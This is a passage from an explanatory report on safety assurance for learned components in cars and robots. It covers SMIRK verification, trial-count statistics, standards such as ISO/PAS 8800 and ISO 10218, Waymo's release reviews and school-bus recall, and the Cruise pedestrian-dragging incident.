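The fifth stage is independent verification. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to break the model and to keep its test data from the developers, who could otherwise fix the model's errors on those particular images without correcting the general weakness. For SMIRK, engineers from a different company did this work. They tested the pedestrian detector alone and then with an anomaly detector, a second model that rejects images unlike the training data.

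| Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false alarms within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector solved the problem of false alarms, but the number of missed images within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. The last row shows that SMIRK did not meet every requirement, although Borg and colleagues concluded that it did. The written requirement allows 1 per cent of sequences to contain two or more misses, while the test report applies a limit of 3 per cent. The result is within the report's limit but exceeds the requirement's, and a trace link alone would not reveal this mismatch.

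The extra misses were also almost all of one figure, the construction worker, who was the only man in the verification data. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose from 74 to 87. The anomaly detector's training data included no construction workers, so the detector probably treated his clothes as an anomaly. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in more than 8 per cent of his images within 50 m, above the requirement's overall limit of 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues checked the children separately because they had the most misses. Most of those were more than 80 m away, where the requirements do not apply, and within 50 m the miss rate for children was only 0.81 per cent. A numerical limit for each type of pedestrian would have exposed the problem with the worker.

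### The fallback outside the model

In the sixth stage, engineers put the model into the complete system, test it there and prepare for its errors. The SMIRK team ran 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. The car braked at the earliest possible moment in all of them, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away, too close for the car to stop. The car also did not brake for any of the cones, cubes and other shapes that the testers put in its path.

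AMLAS requires the system to monitor the model and the conditions while in use. If a detector works only in daylight, for example, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver at dusk. In SMIRK, the driver is also the fallback when the anomaly detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian, because the car then does not brake. SMIRK is designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it, whatever the later images show. This suits a cone, but it also means that the car will not brake for a pedestrian whom the anomaly detector has misjudged once.

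*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor with formally specified rules, which puts the car into a safe state when it detects a failure of the learned component. Engineers can trace and check those rules just as they can the pump's dose limiter. Such a monitor works only where a safe state exists. In emergency braking, neither braking nor continuing is always safe, since a wrong stop can cause a crash from behind.

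### How many clean trials are enough

Testers often find no failures at all, and they then need to know how much this proves. Suppose a component fails in a share p of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n

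To show with 95% confidence that a component fails in no more than 1 of 10,000 cases, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. This number is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, divided by the failure limit. If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 in total, and if two fail, about 63,000. Each subgroup with its own limit of 1 in 10,000 needs its own 30,000 trials, because results for adults are not evidence about children.

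SMIRK's verification data contains 202,712 images with pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scenarios at ten images a second, so consecutive images are almost the same trial. If each scenario counts as one trial, even a perfect result would only support an upper bound of about 1 in 600 on the failure rate. That bound is still optimistic, because the scenarios form a regular grid with three human figures and don't represent real traffic. The 25 system tests, all with correct braking, support a bound of only about 12 per cent.

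The trials also have to resemble actual use, which conflicts with the advice to fill the verification data with difficult cases. A team that tests mostly in fog learns where the model fails but not how often it will fail over a year. It needs one set of data to search for weaknesses and another, sampled from normal use, to estimate the failure rate. The same calculation applies to driverless cars, where the events being measured are far rarer.

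A fallback reduces the number of trials needed. If the system may fail in 1 of 100 encounters because the driver catches those failures, about 300 trials without a failure are enough. But the team then needs evidence that the driver and the system do not fail together.

### What survives a retraining

The hazards, operational design domain, requirements and test scripts remain valid after retraining unless the intended use changes. The test results do not carry over, because 30,000 failure-free trials are evidence only about the version tested. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to repeat the integration and deployment stage for every update.

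The new version can still benefit from some of the old evidence. It fails either where the old version also fails or where the old version succeeds, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of cases that only the new version fails

Suppose the old version has completed 30,000 trials without a failure, so its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The team runs both versions on 300,000 recorded encounters, and they give different answers in 600. People label only those 600, rather than all 300,000, and find no case in which the new version is wrong and the old one right. The rate of such cases is then at most 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000, also with 95 per cent confidence. Together, the two bounds limit the new version's failure rate to 1.1 in 10,000, with at least 90 per cent confidence. This method works for a detector because its answer does not alter the recording.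 To test the braking itself, the team needs a simulator or a test track, because a car that brakes earlier changes what happens next.

The check usually finds new failures. Regression in a learned component means that a new version fails cases an older one passed, often while its average improves, as in the pump example, where results improved for adults and worsened for small children. A detector that finds 9,900 of 10,000 pedestrians might find 9,930 after retraining, by finding 70 it had missed and missing 40 it had found. Similarly, adding SMIRK's anomaly detector cut false alarms by more than nine-tenths but made the system fail on the construction worker.

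The overall limit of 7 per cent allowed this because it compares each version with a fixed number, not with the previous version. A team can limit the loss for each subgroup, as the pump's change plan did for small children, and also list cases that every version must pass, such as past accidents. A rule against any new failure on a large test set would block nearly every release, since retraining almost always changes a few answers. Like any test set, the list becomes less useful with reuse, so testers should keep collecting new examples of each kind of failure.

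### What the rules for cars ask

ISO 26262, the main car safety standard, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that overlooks a construction worker has no fault in this sense, since every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of the intended function, as well as foreseeable misuse. Under it, developers test known dangerous scenarios, then search for unknown ones, and change the function until the remaining risk is acceptable.

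ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds rules for AI in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard expects developers to derive AI safety requirements from sources that include the safety requirements the system design assigns to the AI, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear during operation. The conventional parts of the vehicle stay under ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the two standards together to a learned component that estimates a battery's charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

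*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the hardest step is already complete, which is breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates that testers can verify. The paper argues that this step has not been completed for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. SMIRK supports the objection on a small scale, since its 93 per cent came from an example and not from an accident rate. For language models in cars, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

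### What the European aviation regulator proposes

Aircraft developers normally break a system requirement into smaller ones until each applies to a piece of software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that these requirements may not fully describe a component that learns from data. It wants evidence that the component works within a declared operational domain, along with controls on how developers select and label the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the learned component needs its own operational design domain, which also guides data collection. If the domain includes landing in rain, the developers need images of wet runways.

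EASA sorts AI into four levels, from Level 0, which only processes information, to Level 3, which works with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to fit the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, where AI assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA published further draft guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Both documents are proposals, so aircraft makers can use them to see what evidence the agency is likely to want but cannot yet certify a product against them.

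EASA also suggests questions that authorities should ask applicants early, including what the system should not be used for. Developers rarely have a reason to write that down unprompted, but the answer determines where their test results stop being valid.

### How engineers specify machine learning in practice

Few teams write requirements as carefully as the SMIRK researchers did. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of a public-sector machine learning project, reviews earlier research showing that data scientists rarely receive explicit requirements and that customers struggle to name a performance target. Engineers who build perception systems cannot specify their requirements at the start and rely on operational design domains instead, so they can say where a detector should work before they can say how well. In a survey of 188 practitioners, project leaders and data scientists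 did most of the requirements work. Notebooks, which mix code, results and comments, were their main form of documentation, so an assessor may have to look there to learn why a team chose a threshold.

*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a trained model as a "learned specification derived from data", so a product can behave wrongly even if its code is correct. The paper notes that tested methods for specifying such systems are scarce. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends writing each data requirement, such as how recent or complete the data must be, so that tools can test it automatically. That would suit short development cycles, since a team could rerun the checks whenever new data arrives. But this approach works best for properties that are easy to count. A program can verify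 that 12 per cent of the images show children, but not that those children look like the ones near a particular school.

Requirements for a car's detector also have to pass between companies. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 organisations in the Swedish car industry, including a carmaker, software suppliers and companies that label images. If the carmaker decides that a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, the labelling companies need to know, or the detector will learn a different definition from the training data.

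In the public-sector project, many requirements appeared only after problems such as output in the wrong format or training data that nobody could trace. Others came from contracts and borrowed infrastructure. Late requirements are compatible with the safety methods, since AMLAS includes a log of erroneous behaviour and ISO/PAS 8800 includes weaknesses found in operation as a source of requirements. A team that works in sprints can write a requirement for each problem, with its own data and test, before the next retraining.

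## How do driverless-car operators justify frequent software releases?

Driverless taxis have the most pressing need for new evidence after every retraining, because they use learned components on public roads with nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the most experienced operator. Trained models help its cars recognise what the sensors pick up and predict what other road users will do, and Waymo regularly replaces this software across its fleet. Its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by September 2026.

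### One argument for many releases

Waymo defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a standard that American law also applies to motor vehicles. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the company's safety case sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards, such as a broken camera, come from the vehicle, its sensors and its computers. Behavioural hazards, such as driving past a stopped school bus, come from the way the car drives. Operational hazards, such as a remote helper giving the car a wrong answer, come from the service around it.

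Claims about each layer rest on acceptance criteria, and Waymo checks that the criteria for driving behaviour cover five aspects:

- how badly someone could be hurt
- whether the Waymo car or another road user started the trouble
- whether the car has to obey a rule, avoid a conflict or avoid a collision
- whether the car is in full working order
- whether the criterion judges single events or rates over many miles

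Laying the criteria out this way reveals gaps in testing. For example, a developer might have hundreds of tests in which another driver cuts in but none in which its own car creates the hazard while a sensor is failing.

Waymo uses the same overall safety argument for each software release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the company's safety case as an argument that if Waymo applies its review process rigorously, each release that passes will be acceptably safe. The results for a particular release are evidence within that argument. The FDA's abandoned Pre-Cert pilot also relied on judging a company's process, but Waymo reviews every release as well.

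Waymo has published its method but not the safety case itself, and the 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the process is sensible, but not by what margin a given release passed.

### What a release has to pass

The review applies twelve criteria, and the table shows six of them.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Whether the car does at least as well as a reference driver when others cause a conflict |
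| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Rules of the road | Success per encounter or violations per mile, against a target |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles |
| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed and approved every risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Problems in cars already on the road, with power to suspend the service |

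One of Waymo's reference drivers is a model of a sober person who is watching the conflict. The predicted collision rate combines real crashes with simulated ones. If a test car narrowly misses a cyclist, engineers can simulate the encounter with the new software and see whether it ends in a crash. Such simulations produce far more evidence than real crashes alone, but their value depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves.

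Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior managers weighs the reports and recommends a decision, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets before each evaluation begins. Favarò and colleagues describe no fixed rule for combining the twelve results, so the decision depends on judgement. But they report that a single event has blocked an entire release.

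The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's total mileage, allowing fewer miles in an unfamiliar city, or putting the software on a few cars first. A staged rollout limits the harm from a new fault but can miss rare ones. Suppose a fault appears on average once every million miles, and one car in twenty runs the new software for four weeks in a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. Those cars cover 400,000 miles, and the chance that the fault never appears is about two in three. Once the whole fleet has the software, the fault appears about twice a week.

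### Claims that the fleet can disprove

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers what the developer learns after release. It asks for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus", the indicator might be the number of buses passed per 10,000 encounters, with a limit of one. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is false as written, even if nobody was hurt. The developer has to find the cause and correct the software, the claim or the reasoning that connects them.

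Companies can also use indicators to test assumptions. If the safety case assumes that remote helpers answer the car's questions correctly 999 times in 1,000, the company can check a sample of their answers. An accident count would not reveal a wrong assumption that has not yet led to a crash.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo (2026) reports that in 270 million miles its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. It estimates that they prevented 841 injury crashes in total. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported an 82 per cent reduction in all injury crashes. If that figure still holds, its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

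Analysts compare the crashes that Waymo must report to the federal government with police-reported crashes of human drivers. They have to adjust the human figure because many minor crashes are never reported to police and Waymo's taxis drive on different streets from the average car. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a review of the earlier studies, the analysts corrected for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. Waymo employees did much of this work, and the size of the estimated safety benefit depends partly on their corrections.

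Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The same review describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of new cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so older human-driven cars do not explain the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. Its results agree with the earlier finding that driverless cars improve on human drivers most at intersections.

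Deaths are much harder to measure because they are rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. Showing that its rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did early in 2026, would need more than 50 years to cover that distance.

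Waymo has driven 270 million miles, nearly the smaller number, but at least two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car by the end of 2025. Other drivers appear to have caused both deaths. The national rate also includes fast rural roads, where Waymo seldom drives, and Waymo used many software versions over those 270 million miles.

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars have been safer on average than human drivers, but it combines different software versions and provides little evidence about last month's update. At about 185 injury crashes in 270 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week has between two and three a week. If a new release made these crashes 50 per cent more frequent, Waymo would need roughly ten weeks of driving by the whole fleet to have a good chance of distinguishing the increase from bad luck. The record also omits cases where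 a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that legal and ethical limits should count alongside the average.

### Cruise and the person beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

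Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, reported in January 2024 that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to stay where it was after some types of collision and to move out of the lane after others, including side impacts. One of the cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

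The car therefore followed a requirement for behaviour after a crash, but on the basis of a wrong classification. Cruise's recall report gives no sign of a requirement for cases where the car cannot tell whom or what it has hit. Such a requirement could read "after any collision, the car shall not move until it has established that nobody is underneath". Writing it does not require anticipating a second driver, because people end up under cars in ordinary accidents too. An analyst using STPA, the method the Stuttgart students tried, would ask when the command "pull over" is unsafe, and a person under the car is an obvious answer.

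Test driving was unlikely to reveal the gap. In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company told officials after the crash. Cruise staff had shown them a video but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

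### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo knew the rule, and its cars usually stopped at first. Most of the dates up to December 2025 in the table come from Waymo's own account in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

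| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software that predicts other road users' intentions in a new way |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal schedule |
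| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the fix passes a bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new prediction method, the software could classify a correctly stopped car as blocking the school bus and make it drive on, even though nobody had changed the rule about school buses. The three questions that would have caught the 2016 change to Boeing's MCAS might not have helped here, since a better way of predicting traffic gives the software no new power and removes no safeguard. Rerunning a large set of school-bus encounters on every release would have been a better check. The recall report does not explain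 why Waymo's tests missed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring found a case about a week after the wide release, before police had issued any citations for it. But 38 days passed before the company ordered a fix, and 56 before every car had it. Police issued 12 citations in that time, and no car hit anyone.

The January incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, says that the car stopped and asked a remote helper whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Two months before the incident, Waymo (2025) had announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme. An audit of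 procedures cannot rule out wrong answers from helpers, so the safety case has to allow for some.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district counted 24 violations by mid-January. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana conceded in February that the update was not a total fix, because every encounter with a bus is different.

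The query NHTSA opened in November covers 2,895 cars. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. That does not prove the fix useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. Judging the fix requires the number of violations per encounter, but NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time.

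Waymo has accepted limits on its service in other cases. NHTSA recorded that after Waymo's cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company restricted driving in bad weather until a permanent remedy was ready. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 cars after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that it is keeping them off freeways for now. Pausing service around school hours would have been a similar limit.

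### How far the conditions for short cycles hold

Four conditions helped QUMAS, an Irish software company, work in short cycles: a stable use, an early list of hazards, quick tests, and somebody outside development who could block a release. Driverless taxis meet the first condition fairly well, because their job stays the same while the operational design domain grows. In November 2025, for example, California allowed Waymo to expand into San Diego and Sacramento and to use a new vehicle. Waymo owns its cars, so it can decide where each release may drive and update the fleet within days. A maker of infusion pumps has much less control over the hospitals that use them.

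The list of hazards is weaker than it looks, because both companies had considered crashes and traffic law, yet in both failures a car moved to clear the road when it should have stayed still. Operators have good reasons to keep roads clear, since San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless cars were blocking its engines. Waymo's criteria penalise a car both for delaying others and for breaking traffic rules. When two requirements conflict, the hazard analysis should specify which takes priority, and the team should test situations where both apply.

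In simulation, a team can quickly test each new version on thousands of recorded encounters. But a simulation tests only the situations somebody has included, and real driving takes too long to show whether a single release has made serious crashes more frequent.

### Who outside the company can stop a release

Waymo's Safety Board can refuse a release, and the people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, but all of them work for Waymo. TÜV SÜD audited the safety case programme and remote assistance, but a periodic audit does not involve deciding on each new version. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, objects in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* that no independent party continuously checks whether Waymo's practice matches its claims.

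American regulators act mostly after the event. NHTSA does not approve driving software before release, although it can investigate and demand a recall. California can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise, but only if it learns what happened.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case. They must also monitor and report on their vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance figure that every system must reach. Assessors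 will therefore have to judge manufacturers' safety arguments, as they already do with safety cases like Waymo's.

An older UN rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to check whether new software affects anything the authorities have approved, and to go back to them if it does. An outside body therefore has a say before some releases. The familiar question of which changes count applies here too, and Waymo's new prediction method would have been a hard case.

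AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the June decision produced two texts. One is a UN Regulation, for countries such as Japan and EU members, where authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US supported the rules, but the technical regulation binds American companies only if NHTSA turns it into a national rule.

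## What do makers of humanoid robots write down before the robots work near people?

Makers of humanoid robots, which have two arms and usually two legs, hope to sell one machine for hundreds of jobs, many of them within arm's reach of people, whereas a driverless taxi does one job on roads with published rules. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoid robots to leave their fenced work areas within 18 months and warns that the safety standards are not ready. The much older standards for ordinary industrial robots show what a robot maker normally puts in writing.

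### How a factory makes a robot arm safe

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 applies to the company that builds the robot. Part 2 applies to the integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that Part 2 emphasizes risk assessment. The integrator has to assess every installation separately, because an arm that is harmless when carrying a cardboard box can kill someone when carrying a sheet of steel.

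If the maker of the infusion pump buys a robot arm to pack pumps into cartons, the integrator lists everyone who comes near it, including the cleaner and the technician who clears jams. For each person, the integrator records how the arm could strike or trap them and what prevents it. If the factory later fits a different gripper, the integrator reviews the list again. IDEC, which sells safety equipment, reports that Part 2 is now three times as long and has a new section on contact between people and moving robot parts.

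The usual protection is a fence with a gate that stops the arm when somebody opens it. Without a fence, the integrator can keep the arm far enough from people that it always stops in time:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's movement in that time + margin for measurement error

Engineers assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, and the margin is 0.2 metres, the required distance between the person and the arm is 1.3 metres.

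Alternatively, the integrator can allow contact but limit how hard the arm presses. The 2025 edition includes material from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which allows a steady force of 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. A technician can check both limits with a force gauge.

Both methods depend on safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone crosses a boundary. These must work even when the main program fails, so they run on separate circuits or a separate controller, just as the pump's dose limiter has its own chip. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, from a to e, and level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

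According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the earlier rules required level d for all of a robot's safety functions. Part 2 now gives each function its own default level, which the integrator can replace with the result of a detailed risk assessment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with a few in the 2011 version, and predicts that every robot manufacturer will have gaps to fill.

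### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

Cutting the power makes most machines safer. An arm bolted to the floor, for example, is safe without power because brakes lock its joints. But a robot that balances on two legs can fall over when it loses power. If a 70 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, whereas a 5 kg forearm moving at half a metre per second carries about 0.6 joules.

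Agility Robotics, whose humanoid robot Digit moves containers in warehouses, uses a Category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that Digit has a safety controller whose functions meet level d. However, stopping upright requires the battery, motors, balance sensors and balancing software to keep working for another second or two. The stop is therefore less independent than a robot arm's, and if one of those parts caused the emergency, the robot may fall anyway.

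A slower stop also means a longer distance. The figures below for the walking robot are invented, but they show how much stopping time matters.

| | Fixed arm, 1 m/s | Walking robot, 1 m/s | Walking robot, 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Stopping time | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.75 s |
| Person's approach | 0.80 m | 2.56 m | 1.36 m |
| Robot's movement | 0.30 m | 0.85 m | 0.24 m |
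| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Distance needed | 1.30 m | 3.61 m | 1.80 m |

Few factory aisles leave 3.6 metres free around a machine. Halving the robot's speed cuts the distance to 1.8 metres, but to allow for a fall, the maker of a robot 1.7 metres tall would have to add its height, bringing the distance to 3.5 metres.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Agility's newest model, Digit 5, watches for people and then moves aside, stands still or lowers itself to the floor, depending on where they are. Sitting down partly addresses the risk of a fall, because a robot already sitting can lose power without toppling far.

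### The unfinished standard for robots that balance

Agility proposed a separate ISO standard for machines like Digit, and ISO is now drafting one, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so the full international vote had not yet taken place.

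The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover homes, or robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A planned second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs. For now, integrators who want to put a walking robot in a packing hall have to combine ISO 10218 with their own judgement about falls.

Before Digit 5 came out, Agility's Melonee Wise told Tech Briefs that "there are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with workers without a barrier. Agility says Digit 5 is such a robot, but there is no finished standard that an outsider could use to check the claim. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, few dealt with standards, and the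 standards lagged behind the technology.

### What a general-purpose model changes

ISO 10218 is based on the assumption that the integrator knows what job the robot will do, but a general-purpose robot gets its job from whoever is talking to it. For example, the Californian company Figure AI runs its robots on a vision-language-action model, a trained network that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. A buyer might ask the robot to iron clothes or make soup, although nobody at the factory has assessed the hazards of either task.

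The maker can still set limits on how the robot's body moves, without mentioning a task. One such requirement is "The hand shall not exceed 0.25 metres per second within 1 metre of a person." A separate controller can enforce it by slowing or blocking the movements the model commands, and testers can check it with a crash dummy and a stopwatch. As with the pump's limiter, the test result stays valid when the company retrains the model, as long as the controller and the body don't change.

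Strength is harder to limit. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds, which takes about 220 newtons, well over the 140 newtons that the specification allows against a chest. A fixed limit of 140 newtons would stop the robot doing its job, so it needs full strength when it is alone and must detect when someone is close so that it can use less.

Digit 5 uses cameras and other vision sensors to detect people, with an Nvidia chip to process the data. If a trained model does the detection, the safety function includes a learned component. Level d describes how rarely the equipment fails, so a controller can meet it and work without fault while the detector misses a person lying on the floor. By the 3/n rule, a maker would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss to show by testing alone that such misses happen less than once in a million hours. A fleet of 500 robots working day and night would need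 250 days to log those hours, and much of that evidence would no longer apply once the model was retrained.

Physical limits also don't prevent harm that depends on the objects and circumstances involved. A slow and gentle hand can still pass a knife to a toddler or put a plastic kettle on a hot stove. For these hazards, the maker needs requirements about objects and circumstances, such as "the robot shall not carry hot liquid past a person", and has to test how reliably the model meets them. A narrow operational design domain reduces the number of such hazards. A company that permits its robot to do only laundry, in homes without small children, can look for hazards much as an integrator does.

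### A success rate is not a safety figure

Announcements about robots usually give the share of tasks completed. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success in a proof of concept. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure reported success in 237 of 420 household trials (56 per cent) in homes it had not trained in.

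These figures measure progress in ability, not how safe a robot is to stand next to. Suppose one robot completes 96 of 100 tasks but strikes a worker during one of the 96, while another completes 61 and stops safely in the other 39. The second robot is safer despite its lower score. A dropped part counts as a failure even if it lands in an empty bin, and a correctly placed part counts as a success even if the robot's elbow passes a centimetre from someone's head.

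The failure rates are also on different scales. A robot that packs one part a minute with 96 per cent success fails more than twice an hour, while Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To compare the two, somebody has to sort the robot's failures by what each could have done to a person. A safety record would list the hours spent near people, every contact and its force, every fall, and every near miss.

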